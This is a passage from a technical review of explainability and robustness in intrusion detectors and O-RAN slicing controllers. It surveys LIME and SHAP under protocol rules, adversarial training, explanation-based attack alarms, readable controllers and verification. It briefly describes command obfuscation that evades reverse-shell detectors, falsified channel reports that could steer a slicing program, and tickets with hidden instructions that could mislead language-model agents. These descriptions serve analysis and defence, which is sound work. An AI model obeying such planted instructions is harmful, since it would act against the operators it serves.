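Consider two detectors that score a flow by its packet count $p$ and byte count $b$:

$$f(p,b)=\frac{b}{1000},\qquad g(p,b)=\frac{b}{1000}+\frac{\max(0,\,20p-b)}{100}.$$

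Every valid flow has at least 20 bytes per packet, so the extra term in $g$ is always zero on real traffic, and the detectors always agree there. Suppose we use SHAP to explain a flow of 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, setting missing inputs to zero. For $f$, the byte count gets a score of 1 and the packet count gets 0. For $g$, the scores are reversed, because SHAP queries the detector on an impossible flow with 10 packets and 0 bytes, where $g$ outputs 2. If software first repairs the impossible queries, changing 10 packets with 0 bytes to 10 packets with 200 bytes, and 0 packets with 1,000 bytes to one packet with 1,000 bytes, both detectors get scores of 0.9 for bytes and 0.1 for packets.

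El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation method queries only rule-valid inputs, and two models return the same information for all of those inputs, the method gives both models the same explanation. For gradient-based methods, the models' gradients must match as well as their outputs. The same condition applies to faithfulness tests, since they also query the model on altered inputs.

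They then changed four explanation methods. Their version of LIME first draws a protocol, then takes discrete fields from recorded flows with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous fields and repairs any rule violations. Their version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from benign flows, and one variant also repairs the result. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the input with a reference. They replaced the study's standard reference, a row of zeros with no protocol, with a real training record close to the decision threshold.

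El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the probability that standard explanation methods use impossible inputs, but leave measuring it to future work. If LIME adds independent continuous noise to the largest packet length, the smallest packet length and their range, the probability that the range still equals the largest minus the smallest is zero, so practically every altered record is impossible. How much this distorts the explanation depends on how the model responds to such records.

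The audit covered four public intrusion-detection datasets and three kinds of model, with one neural network and two collections of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). The next table shows how much the top-ranked features overlapped when LIME explained the same input repeatedly, averaged over the three models. A score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means identical sets.

| Dataset | Standard LIME | LIME with protocol rules |
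|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, where standard LIME's seemingly perfect repeatability disappeared once the rules were added. The first two rows are just as informative, because there the rules made the explanations more repeatable. With the rules, repeatability is moderate on all four datasets, while standard LIME ranges from very poor to perfect. A perfect score is suspicious for a method that samples at random. A fixed random seed could produce it, but the paper does not report the seeds.

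The effect on faithfulness is harder to interpret. The audit measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's score and the drop in the model's output when the feature's mean replaces its value. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons. Its average fell from 0.28 to −0.07 on the neural network but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on the random forest. DeepLIFT also overtook integrated gradients in the ranking of the four methods on the neural network. But replacing one field with its mean can itself break the rules, for example by making the mean packet length larger than the maximum. A method that avoids impossible inputs may therefore score badly because the test still uses them. A fair comparison would apply the rules to both the method and the test.

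The researchers also attacked the neural network and then repaired each altered record to follow protocol rules. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the single-step gradient attack fooled the network on 63.7 percent of the records it originally classified correctly, and repair lowered this to 51.5 percent. For a stronger iterative attack, the rate fell from 74.6 to 58.8 percent. Enforcing protocol rules therefore removed only part of the threat. An attacker who searched only among valid records from the start would probably do better, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

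Explanations changed substantially under the repaired single-step attacks. Their similarity before and after an attack was measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. At the same attack strength, using the new reference instead of zeros raised the similarity from 0.32 to 0.48 for integrated gradients and from −0.07 to 0.52 for DeepLIFT, but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.17 for SHAP. About half of these attacks changed the classification, and a faithful explanation should then change too, so low similarity partly reflects the attacks' success.

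The rules raised the average rank correlation between explanations from different models and methods from 0.22 to 0.37, so an analyst would still get different answers from different tools. The rules also make some methods slow. LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation in the prototype, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the standard version, while DeepLIFT took 7 milliseconds. A further experiment suggests that the rankings can differ so much because the features are redundant, and many different sets of counters can support nearly the same decisions. The researchers retrained the classifiers on only the features that one method ranked highest. Removing 90 percent of the input columns this way lowered F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by a median of less than one point.

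### A detector before and after adversarial training

*Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) directly compares explanations before and after robust training, using logs from computers on a network. The detectors look for reverse shells, in which an intruder uses only legitimate tools already installed on a compromised computer to make it open an outgoing connection through which the intruder can control it. The training set had about 533,000 Linux commands, half of them synthetic attacks and half legitimate commands from a company with some 50,000 Linux machines.

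Valid perturbations are easy to define here, since the altered command must still work and the change must appear in the log. Trizna and colleagues reviewed 15 ways to disguise a command. Eleven did not change the model's input, because the shell undoes them before the logging software records the command. The other four remained in the log, including renaming a program and writing an IP address as a single number, so that 127.0.0.1 becomes 2130706433.

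The surviving alterations reduced an ordinary boosted-tree detector's accuracy on fully altered attacks to zero. Adversarial training removed most of this weakness with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered commands, a much better trade-off than in the image experiments. One likely reason is that the attacker had only a short list of working alterations, whereas an image attacker can change every pixel.

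SHAP showed that the two detectors relied on different evidence. In the ordinary detector, the strongest sign of an attack was a full stop, with an average score of 3.05, because dotted IP addresses are common in reverse shells. After adversarial training, the full stop was no longer among the ten strongest signs of an attack, as expected given that rewriting an address as one number removes its dots. The scores largest in magnitude pointed towards legitimate activity: −3.22 for the word "proc", which is common in administrators' commands, and −2.76 for the double quotation mark. Trizna and colleagues explain that the robust detector relies heavily on the absence of suspicious symbols, so the second score mostly reflects commands that contain no quotation mark.

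The new evidence is harder to fake, but when that evidence is a missing symbol, the analyst has nothing in the command to look at. The explanations also didn't clearly become sparser. Among the 20 tokens listed for each detector, the largest score's share of the total fell from 45 to 34 percent, while the combined share of the two largest rose from 57 to 63 percent. One score in the list is out of order and may be a misprint, but correcting it would not reverse either change. The comparison covers only one pair of tree models, so it doesn't show whether a neural network trained on traffic would behave the same way.

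Trizna and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations became more or less faithful. An adequate test would compare how well SHAP's ranking predicts each detector's response to valid alterations, with random rankings as a control. Results from convolutional networks would be a poor substitute, because the columns of a traffic table have no natural order.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that improving one desirable property of a model often harms another, and looks for conflicts between every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty. Adversarial training can widen the gap in accuracy between classes, which in intrusion detection might mean that accuracy falls most on rare attacks. It can also make it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is a concern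 for an operator that trains on customers' traffic. Cresswell acknowledges that positive interactions exist but deliberately collects the negative ones. An engineer can therefore use the paper to decide what to test for, but it isn't evidence that robustness and explanation typically conflict.

### Explanations that reveal an attack

If attacks disturb explanations, a defender can use the disturbance as an alarm. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, tried this on traffic from a testbed of 105 Internet of Things devices. They trained a neural network to separate benign from malicious flows using 39 features, and computed the SHAP scores for each flow. This list of scores, $z=\phi(x)$, is the flow's fingerprint. An autoencoder $A$ learned to reconstruct the fingerprints of unaltered flows,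 and the detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too large:

$$s(x)=\lVert z-A(z)\rVert^2>\tau .$$

The threshold $\tau$ was the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation data. Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 altered ones for each of three attacks. FGSM takes a single gradient step, PGD takes several smaller ones, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the decision.

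| Errors per 10,000 flows | Fingerprint detector | Adversarially trained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean flows flagged as altered | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM attacks missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD attacks missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool attacks missed | 96 | 3,351 |

This is the most favourable result for explanations as a defence in these experiments, but the comparison is hard to assess. The paper describes the baseline in one place as trained on FGSM examples and in another as an autoencoder trained only on clean data. At least one of the FGSM and DeepFool columns in the table of average SHAP scores is also probably wrong, because their values are identical in all 39 rows even though the two attacks work differently and the detector missed different numbers of them.

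The attacks had a size limit but didn't have to follow protocol rules, so some altered flows may have contained impossible values, such as a fraction of a flag. A simple rule check could have caught those without using explanations, and an operator would want to see it as a baseline. False alarms would also be a bigger problem at realistic rates of attack. If 10 flows in 10,000 are altered, the detector will find nearly all of them but also raise about 45 false alarms, so more than four in five alarms will be false. By the paper's formula, the autoencoder learned only from the fingerprints of malicious flows. Ordinary benign flows might therefore look unusual too, and the paper doesn't give separate results for them.

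The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the intrusion detector but did not know about the second detector, which checks its explanations. An attacker who knew about both would look for an alteration that makes the flow appear benign while keeping $s(x)$ below $\tau$. Sharma and colleagues did not test this attack. They cite Noppel and Wressnegger, who argue that explanations can serve as a defence if the explanation method itself resists manipulation. Not all methods do, since attackers have already changed saliency maps without changing the decision.

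Another way to combine robustness and interpretability is to use explanations to simplify a model and then check how far to trust its decisions. *Explainable and robust artificial intelligence for trustworthy resource management in 6G networks* (Abdallah, Çelik and colleagues, 2024) presents a case study of each step. In the first, explanations identify inputs that a reinforcement-learning model for vehicle networks doesn't need, and removing them lets the model handle a larger network. In the second, a tool assesses how credible a neural network's choices are in beam alignment, the task of pointing a base station's narrow radio beam at a user.

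Both uses are practical, and neither requires an attacker. A low credibility score could trigger a slower search for the right beam when the base station is in an unfamiliar radio environment. Removing inputs is riskier for robustness. A counter that changes only during a rare fault will have a low average score in ordinary data, so it would be among the first inputs an engineer removes.

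## Testbed experiments with radio network controllers

In a testbed, a controller changes a working radio system and must then respond to the results, which isn't possible with recorded traffic. Conditions are still milder than in an operator's network. The experiments with clearly described hardware used an emulator, two devices connected by cable, or 14 phones in one building, and none carried paying customers' traffic. Such experiments can show that a method works in a closed loop and meets the control deadline, but not how well it works during rare faults or with hundreds of users per cell.

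Researchers have tried to make these controllers understandable by explaining the neural network, replacing it with rules an engineer can read, or adding a run-time check. Few also tested the controllers on unusual inputs.

### Explaining a controller through its actions

SHAP had proved too slow and too hard to interpret for the slicing controller, so Fiandrino and colleagues designed EXPLORA to describe the controller without inspecting its internals. EXPLORA builds a graph in which each node is an action, such as giving three slices 36, 3 and 11 blocks and assigning each slice a scheduling rule. Each node also stores the KPIs that accompanied the action, and each link represents a change from one action to the next.

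Suppose the controller often moves from 36, 3 and 11 blocks to 30, 3 and 17, and the low-latency buffer usually shrinks afterwards. The graph would suggest that the controller makes this move to drain the buffer. An engineer can use this explanation more easily than a score for a compressed number. But the graph records what happened around an action, which may differ from what the controller computed. If the packet count always changes along with the buffer, the graph can't show which one the controller used.

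Fiandrino and colleagues also used the graph to steer the controller by replacing actions that were likely to perform poorly. They ran EXPLORA as an xApp on Colosseum, the emulator that had supplied the controller's training data. Steering raised the median bitrate by 4 percent and the tail bitrate by 10 percent, so the graph contains useful information about performance. This doesn't establish that the graph is faithful, because a record of past results can improve decisions even if it is wrong about why the controller chose its actions. The record can also go out of date if the traffic mix changes, since an action that used to drain the buffer may stop doing so. An average gain in bitrate doesn't show whether steering helps or harms during such a change.

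Controllers that use forecasts are harder to explain, because they may act on congestion that hasn't happened yet. *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues) points out that a list of influential current readings can mislead when the benefit of an action lies in the future. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SIA, a tool that turns such a controller's behaviour into a symbolic graph and computes how strongly forecasts influence its decisions. SIA runs in less than a millisecond and has exposed timing mismatches in these controllers. An engineer could use such a finding to fix a design, but neither SIA nor EXPLORA can guarantee that the next action will be acceptable. Guo and colleagues consider after-the-fact explanations in general to be plausible but not a form of assurance.

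### Attention weights as explanations

Attention is a part of a neural network that gives each input $i$ a nonnegative weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to one. The output is the weighted sum $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, where the network computes the value $v_i$ from input $i$. The weights look like an attribution that needs no extra computation.

In *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026) built a slicing controller called AE-MAPPO with six attention components. Five cover the slices' current state, patterns over time, interference between slices, uncertainty and alternative actions, and the sixth balances the other five. They argue that explanations drawn from the attention weights must be faithful because the controller uses the same weights to choose its action.

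This argument leaves out the values that the weights multiply. Suppose the buffer has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while the packet count has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The buffer contributes 0.09 to the sum and the packet count contributes 0.5, so an engineer who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the buffer contributed more.

Fatehi and colleagues also add a bonus for good explanations to the controller's reward:

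$$\mathcal E=0.3\Big(1-\frac{H(\alpha)}{\log d}\Big)+0.3\,C+0.4\,\mathrm{corr}\Big(\alpha,\Big|\frac{\partial U}{\partial s}\Big|\Big)$$

The first term rewards sparsity, with $H$ the entropy of the weights and $d$ the number of inputs. $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the weights in similar states, so it rewards input-side stability. The last term, which the paper calls faithfulness, is the correlation between the weights and the sensitivity of the total service quality $U$ to each input. That sensitivity can include effects unrelated to the decision. A weak radio channel lowers throughput whatever the controller does, so attention to the channel can score highly even if it has no influence on the allocation.

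The main demonstration covers a single spike in the low-latency slice's delay. The attention weights pointed to a full buffer (0.89) and interference from broadband traffic (0.76). The controller raised the low-latency slice's share of the blocks from 30 to 55 percent and cut broadband's share from 50 to 30 percent. Low-latency delay fell from 1.15 to 0.98 ms, just under the 1 ms target, and broadband delay rose from 12 to 18 ms. The decision took 18 ms, within the researchers' 25 ms limit.

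One spike is weak evidence, and the controller linked this one to a daily pattern, so it was not an unfamiliar event. It also cannot support the reported reliability of 99.9999 percent, because confirming a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million deliveries without a failure.

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, tested attention more directly, on a 5G testbed that runs the base station's signal processing and the AI models on the same graphics processor. Their model predicts a device's download speed and controls nothing. They treated each method's scores as the weights of a linear model $g$ and measured how well $g$ matched the real model $f$ on inputs $x^{(j)}$ near the current one:

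$$R^2_{\text{loc}}=1-\frac{\sum_j\big(f(x^{(j)})-g(x^{(j)})\big)^2}{\sum_j\big(f(x^{(j)})-\bar f\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the model's average output, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. According to the paper's text, integrated gradients scored about 0.7 to 0.9 over time, SHAP 0.4 to 0.7, and attention below 0.4. Basaran and Dressler conclude that attention is unsuitable for critical applications.

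The paper's other numbers don't fit this ranking. In a comparison of individual time windows, integrated gradients was 0.41 ahead of SHAP and only 0.17 ahead of attention, which would make attention better than SHAP. Swapped labels would explain most of the mismatch. The measure's design also puts attention at a disadvantage, because attention weights can't be negative. If download speed falls as the error rate rises, a good linear model needs a negative weight for the error rate. In a worked example from the same paper, attention and integrated gradients highlighted the same time step.

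The timings are clearer.

| Explanation method | Added by the explanation | Total per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 ms |
| Attention | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Attention with integrated gradients, 5 steps | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP, 16 samples (timed offline) | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms |

All of these would fit within the slicing controller's 250 ms interval, so a slicing xApp has little reason to rely on attention alone. The difference in speed matters for control loops close to 10 ms, where SHAP is too slow. Attention can suggest where an engineer should look first, but showing that it is faithful requires a separate test, such as changing the highlighted reading and checking whether the allocation changes.

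### Formulas in place of a neural controller

The system that Lu and colleagues built, DeRAN, removes the neural policy from the control path. The researchers first train a neural controller, the teacher, and then fit a readable student to its decisions. Engineers define a few concepts, such as stress on the low-latency slice, and list the KPIs that each concept may use. A small neural network computes each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and a search over mathematical expressions finds a formula for each slice's score. For the low-latency slice, one search produced a formula that can be written as

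$$z=c_1\,(1.74+1.26\,c_1+0.62\,c_2)-0.74\,c_3 ,$$

where $c_1$ is stress, $c_2$ the load on the slices and $c_3$ channel quality. With a load of 0.5 and a channel quality of 0.8, raising the stress from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the score from −0.13 to 1.09. An engineer can work this out before the controller ever meets the situation.

Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with several cells and 14 phones. Each controller made 10,000 decisions, one every 500 ms, in each of five runs.

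| Slicing controller | Reward relative to the teacher | Missed throughput targets | Missed delay targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 1.00 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 0.78 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN with a neural network instead of formulas | 0.87 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| DeRAN without its safety shield | 0.62 | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Making the controller readable therefore lowered the reward by 22 percent. The third row suggests that more than half of this loss came from imitating the teacher through a few concepts, and the rest from using formulas. In a second task, deciding when to hand a phone over to another cell, DeRAN used if–then rules and kept 87 percent of the teacher's reward. A neural network with the same concepts did no better, so using rules did not lower the reward. These percentages call for some caution. The handover reward is defined so that it can never be positive, but the paper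 reports values around 0.7. The researchers must therefore have rescaled it, and a percentage depends on where they put zero.

Speed was no obstacle. For slicing, 99 percent of DeRAN's decisions took at most 0.27 ms, compared with 3.8 ms for the teacher.

DeRAN missed fewer service targets than its teacher because of the shield, which the teacher didn't have. The shield first corrects allocations that break fixed limits, such as using more blocks than exist. A small neural network then estimates the risk of a service failure. If the risk is too high, the shield repeats a past decision that worked in the most similar recorded situation. The formula no longer explains the action in that case, so an engineer also has to consult the record. The shield is weaker on unfamiliar traffic because it always picks the most similar recorded situation, even if that situation is very different from the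 current one.

The concepts aren't fully readable either. Lu and colleagues used integrated gradients to check that each concept depended only on its assigned KPIs, but the design already guarantees this. The check can't show that the number called "stress" measures what an engineer means by stress. Concept models for images have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues also identify one of the two KPIs behind "stress" as delay in one place and as the block error rate in another.

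The most useful failure appeared in the handover task. With the retrieval part of the shield switched off, the rules sometimes sent phones back and forth between cells under extreme load, and the 99th-percentile delay rose from 135 to 265 ms. Lu and colleagues don't identify the rule responsible, but a likely cause is one of the three printed rules, which switches a phone to another cell whenever service has degraded, the other cell's signal is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42. If many phones with strong signals from both cells leave crowded cell A for cell B, B becomes crowded, A's load falls below 0.42, and the rule sends the phones back. An engineer could add a minimum time between handovers, but the problem would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

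The experiments varied the load, but Lu and colleagues did not remove, delay or falsify any readings.

### Visible effects that contradict radio physics

An additive model makes the effect of every reading visible by giving each its own curve:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

*Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction* (Al-Hameed, Qazzaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the risk that a slice will miss its service target in the next 2.5 seconds. An engineer can see how a buffer reading affects the predicted risk by looking at the buffer's curve $g_j$. Seven emulated base stations trained the model jointly, sharing model updates but not their data. The researchers tested it on recordings from Colosseum, so its output never changed a network.

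Without constraints, many curves sloped in the wrong direction. In one, the predicted risk rose as channel quality improved, over the whole range. Such a curve accurately shows how the model behaves but would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the network. Al-Hameed and colleagues attribute the problem to correlated KPIs, which let the model assign one KPI's effect to another.

They fixed the direction of eight effects that they considered unambiguous. For instance, a fuller buffer may never lower the predicted risk, and a better channel may never raise it. To measure errors, they divided each curve into small steps and counted those that went in the wrong direction. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen window with a violation than to one without.

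| Model | AUC | AUC with an unseen scheduling rule | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.973 | 0.965 | no curves |
| Additive, unconstrained | 0.943 | 0.927 | 65% |
| Additive, constrained | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0% |

This experiment comes close to testing explanations and robustness together, since it checks both the curves and performance under a distribution shift. Physically correct curves did not transfer better to an unseen scheduling rule. The constrained model lost 0.014 AUC, about as much as the unconstrained one (0.016), and the neural network lost only 0.008. However, a new scheduling rule is a fairly mild change, and correct directions might matter more when correlations between KPIs break down completely.

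It is also unclear how much the constraints themselves reduce AUC. The constrained curves are made of 15 straight segments, while the unconstrained ones come from small neural networks, so the loss of 0.042 AUC includes the effect of using a simpler type of curve. When the researchers also constrained effects whose direction is debatable, such as the number of blocks granted to a slice, AUC fell to 0.836 with no further benefit.

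The constraints provide a limited guarantee against manipulation. An intruder who inflates the reported buffer can cause a false alarm but can never lower the predicted risk. To hide a problem, the intruder would have to report a shorter queue.

### Slicing programs that engineers can edit

A controller can also be a short program. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, had a language model write and revise Python programs, tested each one in a simulator, and used the best as starting points for further revisions. The selected program has 98 lines and runs without the language model.

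The researchers tested the controller on POWDER, an outdoor and laboratory research network in Utah, using a real 5G base station and two devices connected by cable. One device was guaranteed 80 Mbit/s and the other received the remaining capacity. The hard case was a deep fade, in which the first device's signal became so weak that even 90 percent of the resource blocks gave it only 37 Mbit/s. The scoring rule gave no credit for delivering part of the guaranteed rate, so the best response was to release the blocks to the other device.

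The program decides when to release the blocks from the channel quality indicator, which the device reports on a scale up to 15. It updates a moving average of the reports, $\bar c_t=0.3\,c_t+0.7\,\bar c_{t-1}$, and releases the blocks if the average is below 6.5 and at least two of the last three reports are below 6. If reports drop from 15 to 5, the average after $k$ low reports is $5+10\times0.7^k$, which first falls below 6.5 at $k=6$. The program did release the blocks at the sixth low report.

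| Controller | Blocks kept for the guaranteed device in the fade | Throughput of the other device |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained by reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 235.6 Mbit/s |
| Evolved program | 7.9% | 228.6 Mbit/s |
| Best fixed split | 35.0% | 158.2 Mbit/s |
| Second evolved program, with a defect | 86.6% | 38.6 Mbit/s |

The readable program was 3 percent slower than the neural network here. This small difference may not be meaningful, because each controller ran only once per condition, for about two minutes, and the averages include the start of each run. The second program, which a different language model had written, scored low, but the score did not identify the cause. By reading the code, the researchers found that the program overwrote its own release setting at every step, so it could never release any blocks.

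Reading the code also reveals a choice that an operator might reject. According to the researchers' fitted curve, a 5 percent share delivers nothing during a deep fade. The program cuts off the guaranteed customer because 37 Mbit/s scores no better than zero.

The clearest failure under unfamiliar conditions came from a simulation in which the researchers cut the data each block carried over a good channel by 10 percent but left the program's estimate unchanged. The guaranteed device missed its target 79.9 percent of the time, up from 2.4 percent. The failure follows from the code, which assumes that each percentage point of the blocks carries 2.255 Mbit/s at the best channel quality and so requests about 35.5 points. Before the cut, the true rate was 2.39 Mbit/s per point, which gave 84.8 Mbit/s. The cut reduced this to 76.3 Mbit/s, below the 79.5 that counted as success. The program never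 compares its assumption with the measured throughput, so it can't correct the error.

Changing one line to assume 10 percent less per point reduced the misses to 2.2 percent. The researchers knew the cause and size of the error because they had introduced it, but an engineer in a live network would have to find both. The researchers also didn't test the neural network with the same error. It receives the previous throughput as an input, so it might have performed better or worse.

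Readable code can still be wrong. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari inspected five evolved programs that did worse than an expert-written rule in a harder simulation with four guaranteed slices, and found a numerical error in each. One program overestimated the data rate fivefold, and correcting a single number raised its worst-case score from 0.32 to 0.73.

### A decision tree as a run-time check

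An operator can keep the neural controller and have a separate model monitor it. Soundrarajan and colleagues proposed a decision tree for this in October 2025. The tree predicts which slice a user belongs to from the user's bitrate, packet count and buffer size. The user's actual slice is already known, so a wrong prediction is a warning that the user's traffic no longer looks as it did in training. The cause may be a change in traffic, a mistake by the controller or a conflict with another xApp.

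The researchers tested the check on data from two versions of the slicing controller. Accuracy was 0.91 for the version that favours low latency and 0.82 for the version that favours broadband, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. If the check ran on one user at every 250 ms decision, it would make about 22 errors a minute for the first version and 43 for the second. An operator would have to wait for a run of errors before acting, which would delay the warning.

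The lower figure also depends on synthetic data. Soundrarajan and colleagues had few recordings of the broadband version, so they used a generative model to extend them to 10,000 samples. The same number appears in the results, so the score partly reflects how well the check recognises generated records. A generator trained on a small sample is least reliable for rare combinations of readings, which are the ones a safety check most needs to handle.

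The check is also harder to read than a single decision tree, because Soundrarajan and colleagues trained it with XGBoost, which builds many trees in sequence and adds up their outputs. In a single tree with four levels, an engineer can follow a decision through four comparisons. With three slices, 100 rounds of training (an illustrative number) and trees of the same depth, one prediction would involve 300 trees and up to 1,200 comparisons. An engineer would probably need SHAP or a similar method to explain the check.

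A more basic problem is that the check doesn't take the controller's action as an input. Suppose the low-latency buffer is filling and the controller can give the slice either 11 blocks or 1. The user's readings at that moment are the same either way, so the check returns the same answer for both actions. It can react only later, if the bad allocation makes the readings unusual. If the controller already served a slice poorly during training, the check classifies the resulting readings as normal.

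High accuracy therefore shows that the slices have recognisable traffic patterns. The paper also concludes that the controllers' operation is robust, but this doesn't follow, because nobody altered the inputs. It acknowledges that the method checks consistency and offers no formal guarantee.

### What formal verification can prove

For a controller $\pi$, a requirement $\varphi$ and a stated set of inputs $S$, a formal verifier tries to prove that

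$$\varphi\big(s,\pi(s)\big)\ \text{holds for every } s\in S .$$

The requirement might be that the low-latency slice gets at least 8 blocks whenever its buffer is more than 80 percent full. If the proof succeeds, no attack or traffic change within $S$ can make the controller violate that requirement. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside $S$ or requirements that weren't specified.

The computation needed for an exact proof grows quickly. The verifier may have to treat each ReLU neuron's active and zero states as separate cases, so 30 undecided neurons can produce $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. Soundrarajan and colleagues note that, for a controller, the computation also grows exponentially with the number of steps. A proof over several steps also needs a mathematical model of how the radio network responds. Probabilistic methods handle larger models but give weaker guarantees. Soundrarajan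 and colleagues chose trees for their run-time check because exact methods are too slow for near-real-time control.

Readable controllers make some proofs easy because a short calculation can cover every case. If stress is at least 0.6 and the other concepts range from 0 to 1, DeRAN's formula for the low-latency slice gives its lowest score when stress is 0.6, load is 0 and channel quality is 1. That score is $0.6\times(1.74+1.26\times0.6)-0.74\approx0.76$.

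DeRAN's printed formulas may also have a weakness. In the same situation, with broadband demand at its maximum and load at zero, the broadband formula gives a score of 2.36, so broadband would outrank a low-latency slice under considerable stress. With load at 1, the order reverses, with 1.13 for low latency and 0.50 for broadband. Full demand with no load may be impossible in a real network, so the engineer has to decide which combinations are valid before treating this as a fault. The proof also starts from the concepts, so the neural networks that compute them would need a separate proof.

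### Falsified readings and the missing comparison

An attacker can influence an xApp without altering its model. A modified phone can report a false channel quality, and an intruder or malicious xApp with access to the controller platform's shared database can change readings before another xApp uses them. Operators can restrict who may write to the database, reject impossible values, compare related counters, fall back to a fixed allocation when readings disagree, and use adversarial training. In their August 2026 survey of learned control, Lu and colleagues note that earlier surveys of Open RAN security cover weaknesses and threats to the system but don't evaluate the robustness of the learning agents.

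The evolved slicing program shows how readable code can help both attackers and defenders. Its release rule depends only on reported channel quality. If the reports have been steady at 15, three false reports of 1, sent at a nominal rate of one per second, lower the moving average to 5.8 and make the program take nearly all the blocks away from the guaranteed customer. Anyone who can read the code can work this out. A defender can also see the remedy, which is to check whether throughput has fallen before releasing the blocks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari didn't test false reports.

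The experiments on images compared explanations before and after adversarial training. None of the studies of DeRAN, the evolved programs, the constrained additive model, the decision-tree check or the speed predictor used adversarial training, so they can't show whether it would make a radio controller's explanations sparser, steadier or more faithful.

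## Language-model agents and the reasons they give

A language-model agent can state reasons for its decisions in ordinary sentences, which none of the numerical controllers can do. The agent is a large language model with software that lets it use tools. It reads a fault ticket or an operator's instruction, runs a command such as a connectivity test, reads the output, and continues until it has an answer. Deutsche Telekom already uses such an agent. The model generates its stated reasons in the same way as any other text, and engineers have no guarantee that those reasons are the ones that determined the answer.

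The slicing controller reads 90 numbers in a fixed order. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a position paper, contrasts such inputs with the text that an agent receives from system logs, suppliers' software and users' devices. For an agent, an unusual input may be a misleading log line or a ticket with a hidden instruction. Protocol rules exclude a flow of 100 packets with only 1,890 bytes, but no rule excludes a false sentence, so nearly every misleading ticket is a valid perturbation. The limit $\epsilon$ also has no natural counterpart for text, because "the link is down" and "the link is not down" differ by one word but describe opposite states.

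Language models are also slow. *Advanced AI Service Provisioning in O-RAN through LLM Engine Integration* (2026) argues that they don't suit real-time numerical control because they can't respond within 10 ms, the fast end of an xApp's range, and their outputs vary for the same input. They are better suited to slower work, such as diagnosing faults or writing the software that controls the network.

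### Agents that divide spectrum or write the controller

One early experiment put a language model in the control loop anyway. Wu, Farooq and colleagues, in *LLM-xApp*, let GPT-4 set the shares of two slices on a testbed in 2025, with one device on each slice. The prompt described the task and listed earlier allocations with their scores, from worst to best. The score was, in essence,

$$V=\sum_{s}\big[\gamma_s-\beta_s\,(r_s-q_s)^2\big],$$

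where $r_s$ is the average bitrate that slice $s$ received, $q_s$ the bitrate it requested, $\beta_s$ its priority and $\gamma_s$ a constant. The slices requested 40 and 10 Mbit/s, with priorities of 2.5 and 1.

The model outperformed random, equal and proportional allocation, but none of these methods used the score. Suppose the station can deliver 40 Mbit/s in total. A proportional split gives the slices 32 and 8 Mbit/s and loses 164 points. The best split, which an engineer can find with simple algebra, is 37.1 and 2.9 Mbit/s and loses 71. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from the score it received. A simple rule that used the same score would have been a stronger baseline. Wu and colleagues didn't test faulty or misleading inputs, and they didn't score the model's explanations.

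A language model can instead write the controller before deployment, as with the slicing programs that Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari evolved. In *xAppGen*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a system, previously called AutORAN, that turns an operator's request into an xApp. It asks the operator for missing details, retrieves Open RAN documents, writes the program and repairs errors. With GPT-4o, it produced a program that deployed and ran at the first attempt in 92 percent of 25 trials on one anomaly-detection task and 96 percent on another. Without the retrieved documents, the rates fell to 76 and 80 percent.

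A program that runs may still make poor decisions. When detecting radio anomalies, 79 percent of the generated detector's alarms were correct, compared with 95 percent for a detector that researchers designed by hand. This contradicts the paper's claim that the generated xApps did better on every subset of the data. In classifying radio interference, some generated versions were less than 80 percent accurate and others more than 95 percent, so an operator would have to test each version. Reading the code helps only partly, because it may train a neural network whose decision rule is still hard to read. The tests used recorded or live measurements without deliberate corruption, and nobody scored explanations.

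### Right diagnoses with missing evidence

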